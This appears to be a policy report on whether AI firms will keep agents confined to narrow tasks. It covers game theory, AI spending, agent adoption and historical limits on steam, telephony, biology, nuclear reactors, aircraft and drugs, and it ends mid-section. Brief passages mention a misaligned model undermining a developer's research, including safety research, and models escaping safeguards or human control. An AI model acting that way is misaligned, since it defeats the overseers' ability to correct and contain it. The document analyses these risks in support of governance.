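Even if a company would rather keep its AI restricted to narrow tasks, competition can make that expensive. Suppose two firms sell AI systems that process insurance claims, and each must either limit its system to narrow tasks or let it handle whole claims unsupervised. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

| | B restricts | B widens |
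|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 10, 10 | 5, 14 |
| **A widens** | 14, 5 | 8, 8 |

If B restricts, A earns 14 by widening and 10 by restricting. If B widens, A earns 8 by widening and 5 by restricting. Widening is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both widen and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had restricted.

An added cost for widening can lead both firms to restrict. Suppose a firm that widens expects to pay an average of c million dollars a year for the harm its system causes, perhaps because the law makes it liable. If B restricts, A earns 14 − c by widening and 10 by restricting, so it restricts when c is above 4. If B widens, A earns 8 − c by widening and 5 by restricting, so it restricts when c is above 3. If c is above 4, each firm does best by restricting regardless of what the other does, so both restrict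 and earn 10.

With a smaller cost, one or both firms may still widen. If c is 3.5, one firm widens and earns 10.5, while the other restricts because it earns 5 that way and would earn 4.5 if it also widened. If c is 2, both widen and earn only 6 each. The people harmed might receive compensation, but the risk would remain.

The cost also deters a firm only if the firm would actually pay it. A 1% yearly chance of causing $500 million of harm averages $5 million a year, which is enough to deter both firms. But a firm worth only $100 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $1 million a year and it widens the AI's tasks. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe caused by AI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

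Firms that compete for many years might restrain each other without any law. Suppose each of two firms limits its AI to narrow tasks as long as the other does, and permanently widens the range of tasks if the other widens its own. A firm that breaks the arrangement gains 4 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. It does better to keep the limit if it values next year's profit at two thirds or more of this year's. But each firm would need to see what the other was doing, and a firm that expected a one-year lead to decide the whole market would have little reason to hold back.

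The example also assumes that widening increases a firm's earnings. If agents were so unreliable that a firm widening alone earned 9 instead of 14, each firm would do best by copying the other. Both could then keep their limits indefinitely, but either might widen just because it expected its rival to.

Anthropic describes a similar problem in its prospectus. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own and that its business plan depends on using AI to automate AI research. Anthropic tells investors that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. It also warns, Nolan reports, that Claude writes a growing share of its code and increasingly performs its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic is widening its own use of AI, and citing competition as a reason, while acknowledging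 the danger. The warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks this danger is, because companies list many risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Spending that depends on heavy use

AI developers have also committed to spending that they can recover only if customers use a great deal of AI. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion, most of it for computing and infrastructure. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. But revenue is growing quickly, up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

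Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it attributed mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. It made a profit excluding stock-based pay and charges for charitable donations. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts held back revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. A company with large fixed commitments and falling prices has to sell more computing, and an agent that works for hours uses much more of it than a chatbot that answers a question.

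In *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) applies this reasoning to the whole industry. Trillions of dollars of spending on data centres depend largely on the expectation that agents will use most of the new capacity. Olson estimates that agent use would have to increase by 2,000% to 3,000% to justify the investment. She doesn't explain how she arrived at this figure, so it is only a rough guide.

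The commercial pressure falls mainly on developers, which have data centres to pay for. A clinic that uses AI to draft letters gains nothing by using more computing than the letters need. But the developer sets the prices, features and defaults, so it can make broad permissions the easiest choice for the clinic.

A developer may not need unsupervised agents to make money. In Anthropic's February analysis, a person appeared to be involved in most actions by its customers' agents, which suggests that supervised work already brings in substantial revenue. That fits Aguirre's expectation of a large industry built on Tool AI, though it doesn't show that such an industry could repay current levels of spending.

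### Returns on agents so far

Many companies have earned little from agents. Olson cites a review by the research firm Gartner that found fewer than 10% of businesses' agent deployments led to a "robust" return on investment. Salesforce has struggled to attract customers to Agentforce, its nearly two-year-old agent service for businesses.

Gartner also found that agents worked best on very specific tasks, such as matching invoices with purchase orders or answering questions about payroll. This is a commercial reason for narrow deployment, but Olson points out that cheaper traditional software may be able to do tasks with clear rules. An accounts department doesn't need a language model to compare two totals, though it may need one to find the total on an invoice with an unfamiliar layout.

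Consumers have been slow to let agents buy things for them. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, about one in 635,000 of the 320 million total. The chief executive of the delivery company DoorDash spoke of "maybe several hundred orders in total". At Airbnb, agents made a negligible share of nearly half a million daily bookings.

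These counts are better evidence about simple errands than about agents in general. Uber's chief executive said that customers take a median of 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order food. Suppose a customer's time is worth $30 an hour and a wrong food order wastes $30. Saving 90 seconds is worth 75 cents, so the agent has to get at least 30/30.75, or 97.6%, of orders right to be worth using. A customer who checks every order before paying saves hardly any time. Airbnb has a different problem that a more reliable agent wouldn't solve, because 80% of travellers say they enjoy researching their trips.

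The agents were also new. Two of the main ones, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, had launched only in September. Olson writes that Muse reached 10 million users in the United States and Canada within about six weeks, and that more than a quarter of them used it every day. But it couldn't access services from Apple, Amazon or several large banks, and some users felt they had to check that it had read a bill correctly or put the right items in the basket. Low order counts in November therefore don't show that people have rejected agents.

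Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb are building their own AI tools. Uber Eats customers can upload a handwritten grocery list, and AI fills a basket with the items. Osmonbekov reports that these baskets are roughly twice the average size. People who write out grocery lists may buy more anyway, so the tool might not have caused the difference. Airbnb plans to begin releasing an agent early in 2027 and eventually wants it to help guests plan entire trips. The agent would still be limited to travel on Airbnb, but its task would be much broader than filling a basket.

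### Companies that scaled back

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to sort incoming calls, but it later reversed the plan. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The Finance Sector Union countered that calls were increasing and took the case to the workplace tribunal.

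On August 21 the bank reversed the cuts and apologised to the staff. It said in a statement, quoted in the Cootamundra Herald, that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It also told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that it had been wrong to cut them. The employees could keep their jobs, move to other work at the bank or leave.

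Olson writes that the bank changed course after its AI agents led to a surge in calls. The bank attributed the change to its own poor assessment of how many staff it needed, so Olson's account is closer to the union's. The union's campaign and the tribunal case may also have influenced the decision, so the reversal isn't clear evidence that the technology failed.

The bank withdrew the job cuts without adopting a lasting limit on automation, and it has since extended its use of AI. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* describes plans to expand an agent that connects customers to the right kind of support into more parts of the business. The agent's job is still narrow, but more customers will deal with it.

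Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that some other employers have also reconsidered, having found that human judgment is still critical in many roles. Rehiring doesn't necessarily mean that a company has reduced what its AI does, though, since it may have hired people to handle the cases the system gets wrong. The IBM team that replaced its agent with a predefined workflow is a clearer example of a return to narrower automation, but it is only one case from Lee and colleagues' interviews with 35 developers.

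The reasons companies give for these retreats mostly suggest a pause, rather than a norm they would keep even after agents become reliable enough to work without limits. The IBM team wanted more repeatable results, and a better agent might provide them. The US banks that tightened controls in November 2026 were worried about models escaping their safeguards, which is a more lasting reason, but better safeguards could remove that worry too. Airbnb's customers may keep choosing their own holidays however good agents become, but that preference is about travel and won't stop an insurer from automating claims.

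Zou and colleagues' formula also predicts a pause, because a reviewer stops being worth the cost once the agent does well enough alone. A company that kept paying for a reviewer after that point, while its rivals dropped theirs, would be much better evidence of a norm. None of the companies that scaled back has yet faced that choice.

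## Past limits that rested on firms and professions

Firms and professions in other fields have faced that choice. An engine maker refused to build high-pressure steam engines, a telephone company designed its exchanges for one dependable service, and biologists held back from certain experiments. No licensing authority backed these limits at first, so they relied mostly on people's willingness to respect them. Useful points of comparison are who set each limit, who gained by breaking it, how anyone would notice a breach, and what ended or preserved the limit.

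### Watt's refusal to use high pressure

The engines that James Watt and Matthew Boulton sold in the late eighteenth century drew most of their power from a vacuum. Steam filled a cylinder, a separate condenser turned it back into water, and the drop in pressure moved the piston. Boilers of the period rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. A high-pressure engine does not need a condenser, because the steam's own pressure pushes the piston and the steam then escapes into the air.

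Watt described a high-pressure steam engine in a letter of 1769 but never built one. *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022), a history of the early Mississippi steamboats, recounts that he opposed such engines until his death in 1819. Their boilers could explode and kill anyone nearby, but Watt also had a business to protect from competitors.

Watt's patent expired in 1800, and high-pressure engines appeared soon afterwards. According to an article in Mises Daily, Watt had used the patent to block them. *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (Selgin and Turner, 2011) accepts the timing but attributes the delay to other causes, including a common belief that the engines were too risky. *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?* (Bottomley, 2021) uses archives to show that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to sue and eventually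 willing to license their technology.

Events in the United States also suggest that the patent wasn't the main obstacle. The British patent had no force there, yet high-pressure engines appeared at about the same time as in Britain. Oliver Evans had one running in Philadelphia by 1802. Around that time, ironworkers learned to roll larger plates of wrought iron and drill matching rivet holes, which made strong boilers easier to build.

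After 1800 Watt could only try to persuade people. In 1803 an engine designed by his Cornish rival Richard Trevithick exploded at Greenwich, killing four people. Trevithick's letters about it appear in his son Francis's biography, *Life of Richard Trevithick*. The boy in charge of the engine had gone to catch eels, and the labourer he left behind stopped it without removing a spanner that held down the safety valve.

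Trevithick said that Boulton and Watt told a customer the risk of high-pressure steam was "too great to be left to careless enginemen", and that they tried to get Parliament to stop his engines. He was a competitor with a grievance, so his account of their motives may be unfair. He did add a second safety valve and a pressure gauge to his design.

Buyers had good reasons to ignore Watt. Samuel Homfray, an ironmaster who backed Trevithick, reported in 1804 that one of the new engines rolled 130 tons of iron a week, while a larger Boulton and Watt engine nearby rolled 90 tons on about the same amount of coal. Evans's engines burned somewhat more fuel than Watt's, but they cost half as much, and a 24-horsepower engine weighed a quarter as much. They suited the American interior, where wood was plentiful and capital was scarce.

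High-pressure steam engines spread unevenly in Britain. Nuvolari and Verspagen (2009), in *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50*, found that Cornish engineers led their development while Lancashire continued to favour Watt's low-pressure engine. In an essay comparing steam with software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), the computer scientist Nancy Leveson thinks that some well-publicised accidents and Watt's campaign against high pressure slowed adoption in England. Watt refused to build high-pressure engines, but he could not stop other engineers, many of them poorly trained, from building them.

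### Boiler explosions and voluntary inspection

A parliamentary committee later counted only three deaths from British boiler explosions between 1800 and 1809. Trevithick reported more than that at Greenwich alone, so the early figures are too low. The count reached 209 in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s. Bartrip finds that from about 1840, deaths rose faster than the total power of the country's stationary engines.

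Engineers had fitted safety valves, but some operators put bricks on them to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Nobody outside a factory could tell that its boiler was running at a dangerous pressure. When a boiler exploded, a coroner's jury with little knowledge of boilers usually called the deaths accidental.

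In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers founded an association to inspect its members' boilers. Fairbairn wrote that it would also remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Its inspectors could only give advice. Insurance companies soon offered inspections too, but by 1870 these private inspectors together covered fewer than 20,000 of Britain's estimated 100,000 to 200,000 boilers.

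The boilers that insurers inspected were probably safer than average to begin with, because careful owners were more likely to pay for inspection. When an insurer found a dangerous boiler, it could refuse to renew the policy, but it couldn't shut the boiler down. Some owners kept using rejected boilers, and some of those boilers exploded. The inspection companies also opposed compulsory inspection, and their lobbying was probably why a bill to introduce it failed in 1869.

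Parliament eventually passed a much weaker law, which the Manchester association had helped draft, according to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*. The *Boiler Explosions Act, 1882* (Irish Statute Book) required a boiler's owner or user to report an explosion to the government within 24 hours. The government could then hold an inquiry, but the law did not require anyone to inspect boilers before an explosion.

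Deaths were already falling, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 51 a year between 1878 and 1881. Bartrip lists possible reasons, including stronger steel, machine riveting, private inspection and better-educated workers, but cannot say how much each contributed.

American steamboats also became safer before effective regulation. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated how far passengers and crews travelled on the western rivers each year. Their figures imply four boiler explosions in 1825 and ten in 1851, while the distance travelled grew about 36-fold, so explosions per mile travelled fell by 93%. They found that a federal law of 1838 made little difference, but a stricter one in 1852 sharply reduced explosions at first.

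Part of the improvement came from learning why boilers failed. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that filled the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. Water levels fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Builders later added a separate pump that kept running. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to blow up test boilers in a quarry, and disproved a popular theory that water inside them turned into explosive hydrogen.

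Engineers made high pressure safer rather than returning to Watt's limit, and American engineers and insurers eventually adopted uniform codes for building boilers. When electricity was introduced, Thomas Edison campaigned against high voltage, while the inventor Elihu Thomson designed safety devices for it. Leveson concludes from both cases that Thomson's approach is more practical than limiting what people may do with a technology.

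This is a serious argument against confining AI to narrow tasks, but it depends on people being able to recover from accidents and learn from them. Even after the worst boiler explosions, engineers could study the wreckage and build better boilers. Leveson herself notes that computers now control systems in which even a few accidents could be disastrous. Her lesson applies well to an AI agent that misdirects invoices, but much less well to one that could escape human control.

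### The Bell System's exchanges and the Internet

The Bell System, which provided most American telephone service for much of the twentieth century, set itself strict reliability targets. *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors* (Toy, 1978) describes computerised exchanges that Bell designed to be out of service for no more than a few minutes a year. Bell also aimed to mishandle no more than one call in 10,000.

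To achieve this, Bell gave each exchange two copies of its processor. In the first large exchanges, both copies did the same work in step, and circuits compared their results. If the results differed, a program worked out which copy was faulty and took it out of service, and the other copy continued alone while staff made the repair. The exchange would then go down only if the second copy failed before they finished. For two identical copies, the average time until that happens is about

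μ/(2λ²)

Here λ is the rate at which one copy fails, and μ is one divided by the repair time. If a copy fails once in 1,000 hours and takes two hours to repair, the pair lasts an average of 250,000 hours, or about 28 years. Halving the repair time doubles this figure, and halving the failure rate quadruples it.

The formula assumes that the copies fail independently and that the switch between them always works. In practice, hardware faults caused only 20% of the processors' downtime. Software errors caused 15%, staff mistakes 30%, and problems in detecting faults and recovering from them 35%. The first exchanges had a narrow task and duplicated equipment, but they still had many outages when they entered service in 1965. Bell spent a decade reducing the outages and needed years of real use to find out what went wrong.

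Bell's target did not rule out other services, but the network it built was hard to change. *No. 1 ESS System Organization and Objectives* (1964), one of Bell's papers on the new exchanges, explains that each new exchange had to work with a very large number of older ones, so improving the whole network would take years. Bell also restricted what customers could attach to its lines until the federal communications regulator overruled it in 1968.

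The Internet's designers made fewer guarantees. Their network splits data into packets and attempts to deliver each one, but some may not arrive. The equipment in the middle can forward a packet without identifying whether it belongs to an email, a film or a telephone call. Programmers can therefore create a new service by writing software for the computers at either end, without asking the network's owners to rebuild anything. Many early uses could also tolerate faults, since an email that arrives a minute late does little harm.

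Engineers then built reliability on top of this network. The receiving computer confirms which packets have arrived, and the sender resends the missing ones. If the network loses one packet in 100 and the losses are independent, three attempts will all fail only once in a million. Companies also run copies of important services in several places, so one can take over from another. As these methods improved, telephone companies moved many of their calls onto Internet technology.

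Supporters of general AI could hope for the same sequence, with broad usefulness first and reliability later, but AI errors can be harder to detect and undo than lost packets. Resending a packet works because a computer can tell that it is missing and sending it twice does no damage. An accounts department may not know that its AI system has accepted a forged letter, and it can't recover the money by running the system again.

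### The Asilomar limits on recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer-causing genes or resistance to antibiotics. In 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

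The following February, researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with containment rules that became stricter with an experiment's apparent risk. Some experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions, while others required special sealed rooms, or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed not to attempt the most dangerous experiments yet.

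Researchers who wanted to publish first had a reason to break these limits, and so did companies hoping to make drugs with the new technique. A breach would have been easy to hide. But many American biologists depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health, which turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from institutions that ignored them. The guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, although some chose to follow them.

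The institutes began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s, after experiments and growing experience gave little support to the original fears. Pressure from scientists and the new biotechnology industry also influenced the change. Still, officials could lower the limits one level at a time, and researchers could test some of the feared dangers under containment. A company that restricts an AI system can copy both features if it can test the danger safely.

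### Restraint on editing human embryos

If a doctor edits the genes of a human embryo and uses it to start a pregnancy, the child may pass the changes on to later generations. At an international summit in 2015, scientists said it would be irresponsible to do this before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. They did not object to laboratory research on embryos that nobody would implant.

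In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Some foreign scientists had known about his plans but had not alerted the public. The profession therefore neither prevented the breach nor exposed it in time. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

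Few researchers seem to have followed his example. Professional disapproval may be one reason, but many countries also prohibit the practice, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it. Demand has been limited too, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can test several embryos and implant one without the disease.

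Companies are now putting more pressure on this restraint. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to research embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Research doesn't break the limit scientists set in 2015. But investors usually expect a product eventually, so the companies may have to choose between keeping the limit and earning a return.

### AI's single-task period

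For decades, AI researchers also mostly built systems for one task. Deep Blue played chess, other programs filtered spam or read handwriting, and none could do another's task. Researchers had never agreed to avoid general systems, although their work can look like restraint in hindsight. As early as the 1950s, some of them named a program the General Problem Solver.

Developers built narrow systems because those were the ones that worked. Each new task usually required its own rules or labelled examples, and skill at one task rarely carried over to another. With large language models, a developer could train one model on a broad collection of text, and users could then give it a new task by describing the task or showing it a few examples. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each.

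The habit of building single-task systems ended without anyone breaking a rule, because most developers had only technical reasons for it and those reasons disappeared. The short, fixed workflows that Pan and colleagues found in 2025 may end the same way if companies chose them only because agents were unreliable.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who set the limit | Who gained by breaking it | How people noticed a breach | What ended or preserved it |
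|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure steam | Watt and his firm | Rival engine makers and their customers | Competitors sold the engines openly, but dangerous use often showed only in an explosion | Cheaper, lighter engines ended it |
| Bell's exchanges | One dominant company | Makers and users of new services | Outages were obvious, and the Internet grew in the open | A more general network ended it |
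| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, then their main US funder | Researchers and drug companies | Mostly through reports from laboratories | Funding rules preserved it until evidence and pressure led officials to relax it |
| Embryo editing | Scientists, alongside national laws | Ambitious researchers, and now start-ups | He announced the births | Law, disapproval and low demand have largely preserved it |
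| Single-task AI | Nobody | Developers and users of general models | There was no rule to break | Better methods ended it |

AI developers are closer to Watt's position than the Asilomar biologists were, because their rivals don't depend on them for money or permission. Customers also gain immediately from a more capable system, as mine owners and ironmasters did from high-pressure steam. Unless outsiders can inspect its logs, a company that secretly lets an agent work beyond its approved tasks may be as hard to catch as a factory that overloaded its boiler.

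Watt's limit also depended on his competitors agreeing with him about the danger. The biologists agreed among themselves, and their main funder could also punish a breach. AI companies that want a lasting limit could look for similar pressure from large customers or insurers, though British boiler insurers had little power over owners who could go without insurance.

Although these five cases can suggest what to look for, they don't show how often voluntary limits last. They are well known partly because they involved dramatic events, such as an explosion, a famous conference or a scandal. Historians have less reason to write about a firm that quietly kept a limit for 50 years, or one that dropped a limit after a week. Of the five, only the restraint on embryo editing is still largely in place. Even if the cases were a random sample, one survivor in five would be consistent with a true survival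 rate from about 1% to 72%.

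## Past limits enforced by a licensing authority

A licence lets a government enforce a limit. In the United States, a company needs an agency's permission before it runs a reactor, sells a new type of airliner or markets a new medicine, so it can't simply carry on despite other people's objections, as Trevithick did. Ambitious uses have still gone beyond what the agencies had evidence for, in a different way in each industry.

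### Reactors larger than anyone had run

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, largely because officials feared that the Soviet Union would develop it first. Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), published by the present US regulator, concludes that one agency could not do both jobs.

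The conflict showed in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The commission's panel of outside experts reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The commission issued a construction permit anyway, by three votes to one, on condition that the utilities resolve the doubts before starting the reactor. One commissioner explained that waiting "might delay a very important program".

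In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 515-megawatt nuclear plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on it but attract other customers. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Designs grew from 500 megawatts to 800 and then 1,000, although operators had experience only with units of about 200 megawatts or less. By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the commission had issued permits for 38 larger reactors, whose designs therefore could not draw on its operating experience.

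The commission had helped create this demand. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) lists the commission's demonstration programme among the causes of the 222 gigawatts of capacity that utilities ordered in the 12 years after the first private order. The commission's safety staff could not keep up. Between 1965 and 1970 the staff grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%, which left each person with nearly five times as many cases.

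Building larger reactors also changed the safety problem. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, and a larger core gives off more. Manufacturers did not proportionally enlarge the containment building, the last barrier around the reactor. Experts had been confident that containment would hold in a small reactor even if the core melted, but in 1967 a task force reported that it might not hold in a large one. The public's safety then depended mainly on the emergency cooling system, which engineers had hardly tested.

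In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 12 feet in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it escaped through the same break that had drained the model. The tests showed that the commission's methods for predicting such an accident were unreliable, though they didn't prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways. The commission tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It then rushed out interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could produce, which could force some plants to run at lower power.

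### What the larger reactors cost

Builders expected larger nuclear plants to cost less per unit of power. The Energy Information Administration's 1986 report *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* compared utilities' first estimates with the actual costs. The costs below are per kilowatt of capacity in 1982 dollars, excluding financing charges.

| Construction began | Estimated cost | Actual cost | Estimated time | Actual time |
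|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 52 months | 91 months |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 months | 132 months |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 months | 132 months |

The last row includes some plants that were only about 90% complete, for which the analysts used the latest estimates.

A plant 25% larger was about 7% more expensive per kilowatt once its longer building time was counted. With the same building time, it would have cost about 12% less per kilowatt, but it took about 18% longer to build, and the longer time was associated with a 22% higher cost (0.88 × 1.22 = 1.07).

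Building time is a proxy here for several causes that the analysts could not measure separately, including redesign, idle workers and new safety rules introduced when a plant was half built. The new rules may explain part of the cost increase but not all of it, because utilities that managed their own construction paid about 35% less than those that hired an outside manager. The commission had also licensed the large designs before it knew what rules they needed, which made changes during construction more likely.

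### A size limit that came late

The Atomic Energy Commission (1973) eventually limited reactor size in a December 1973 guide, which capped new reactors at 3,800 megawatts of heat, enough for roughly 1,300 megawatts of electricity, until at least 1979. The commission wanted experience with large plants before anyone built larger ones, and it hoped that a stable size would make designs easier to standardise. Designs had already reached about 1,300 megawatts of electricity, while the first 1,100-megawatt plants were only just starting up. The cap therefore prevented further growth but did not undo the growth that had worried the safety experts.

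The cap stayed in place for decades after its first deadline. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew it in a *Regulatory Guide* notice dated June 2007, having already approved some larger designs case by case. But American utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978, so few companies had a reason to challenge the cap for much of that time.

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission and gave responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a statistical study of American reactors, offers some evidence that stricter licensing helped. It found that a 10% longer review was associated with about 4% fewer reportable safety events per month once the plant was running. The result held up under many checks, but reactors with long reviews may have differed in other ways, and the length of a review doesn't measure its independence.

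Having an independent regulator did not prevent the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, operators misread the situation, and about half of a reactor's core melted. Containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped. Regulators had concentrated on large broken pipes and neglected small faults. Similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to study operating data and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant.

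A government can also pressure an independent agency later. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank, describes how the federal government has directed the NRC to change its practices as part of an effort to build more reactors.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for steep, fast turns that airline pilots hardly ever make.

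In 2016, while the aircraft was making test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. It raised the most MCAS could move the stabiliser at one time from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reports the US Transportation Department's inspector general's finding that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not reviewed the original MCAS in detail because Boeing had indicated that it would seldom activate. Boeing then sent the agency no documents detailing the increase in power. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers did not.

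According to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, Boeing had also described MCAS as a modification of a system on the previous 737, so the FAA gave it little attention. In a report quoted by Good Morning America, congressional investigators concluded that Boeing wanted to avoid the closer scrutiny and extra pilot training that a new system might have brought.

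The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the agency first reserved the review of MCAS on the 737 Max for itself, but handed final approval to Boeing late in the process. Boeing's share of the certification plans across the aircraft rose from a third to nearly 90% in three years, according to the inspector general's charts cited by Negroni in *Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*.

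The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* explains that MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the aircraft, relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people aboard. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019, killing 157. The FAA did not do its own detailed analysis of MCAS until January 2019, between the two crashes. Several of its engineers said they had never before had a full picture of how the system worked, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

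The House report, written by Democratic staff, blames both Boeing and the FAA in strong language. Its most useful observation for other licensing systems, which doesn't depend on that judgment, is that Boeing and the FAA both suggested the certification had followed the rules. This means an aircraft could pass every required step while a dangerous change went unexamined.

The same thing could happen with an AI product if, for example, an engineer raised the refund assistant's $50 limit after a regulator had approved it. Developers update models far more often than Boeing redesigns aircraft, so an AI regulator would have many more changes to track.

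### Medicines prescribed for other uses

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines for stated conditions, much as a task boundary lists the approved uses of an AI system. The approval restricts how the manufacturer may promote the drug, but doctors can legally prescribe it for any other use, a practice called off-label prescribing.

In *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025) examined about 1.6 million American prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 and classed 25% as off-label. They counted a prescription as on-label if the drug was approved for any condition the patient had. When they required the drug to be approved for the condition linked to the prescription, the off-label share rose to about 43%. Earlier studies they cite found shares of 11% in Quebec, 21% for 160 common drugs in the United States,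 and 30% to 38% in a survey of American doctors' offices.

Off-label prescribing is much more common for some drugs and specialties. The FDA approved trazodone for depression in 1981, but doctors often prescribe it for insomnia and anxiety. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that at least 85% of the roughly 24 million trazodone prescriptions Americans filled in 2019 were off-label. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates of 50% to 75% off-label use for cancer therapies, and a study in which 62% of children's outpatient visits led to an off-label prescription.

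According to *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing*, the study that found a 21% off-label share also found that 73% of those uses lacked scientific evidence. These made up about 15% of all the prescriptions the study covered. The FDA had required trials of each drug for one purpose, but doctors were prescribing it for another without comparable proof that it worked.

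The freedom to prescribe off-label also helps patients. Companies often don't test medicines on children or on people with rare diseases, and a doctor may find a good new use for an old drug. Blankart and Lichtenberg found that off-label use was associated with worse health, but this may be because very ill patients had run out of approved options. Off-label prescriptions were also slightly less likely than on-label ones to go to a patient with a condition that made the drug risky (49% compared with 56%). The high off-label share therefore shows that approval did not confine use, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm.

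A government can regulate use and still allow exceptions. A Chinese law of 2021 allows off-label prescribing if there is good evidence for it, no better treatment exists and the patient consents. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* cites a review of one hospital's obstetrics department, where the share of off-label use without sufficient evidence fell after the change from 8.3% to 2.5% for outpatients and from 30% to 9% for inpatients. The review covered only one department over two half-year periods, so other changes could have contributed.

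An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can log requests and refuse those outside the approved uses, whereas a drug company can't see what doctors prescribe its pills for. The developer loses this control if anyone can download the model.

### Driverless metros

Fully automatic passenger trains have run in Kobe, Japan, since 1981 and in Lille, France, since 1983, and many other cities have built driverless lines since. The trains run on their own tracks with no road crossings, and platforms often have doors that open only when a train has stopped. A central system tracks each train and keeps it a safe distance from the next. If a train loses contact with that system, it can normally stop where it is, which gives it a simple minimal risk condition.

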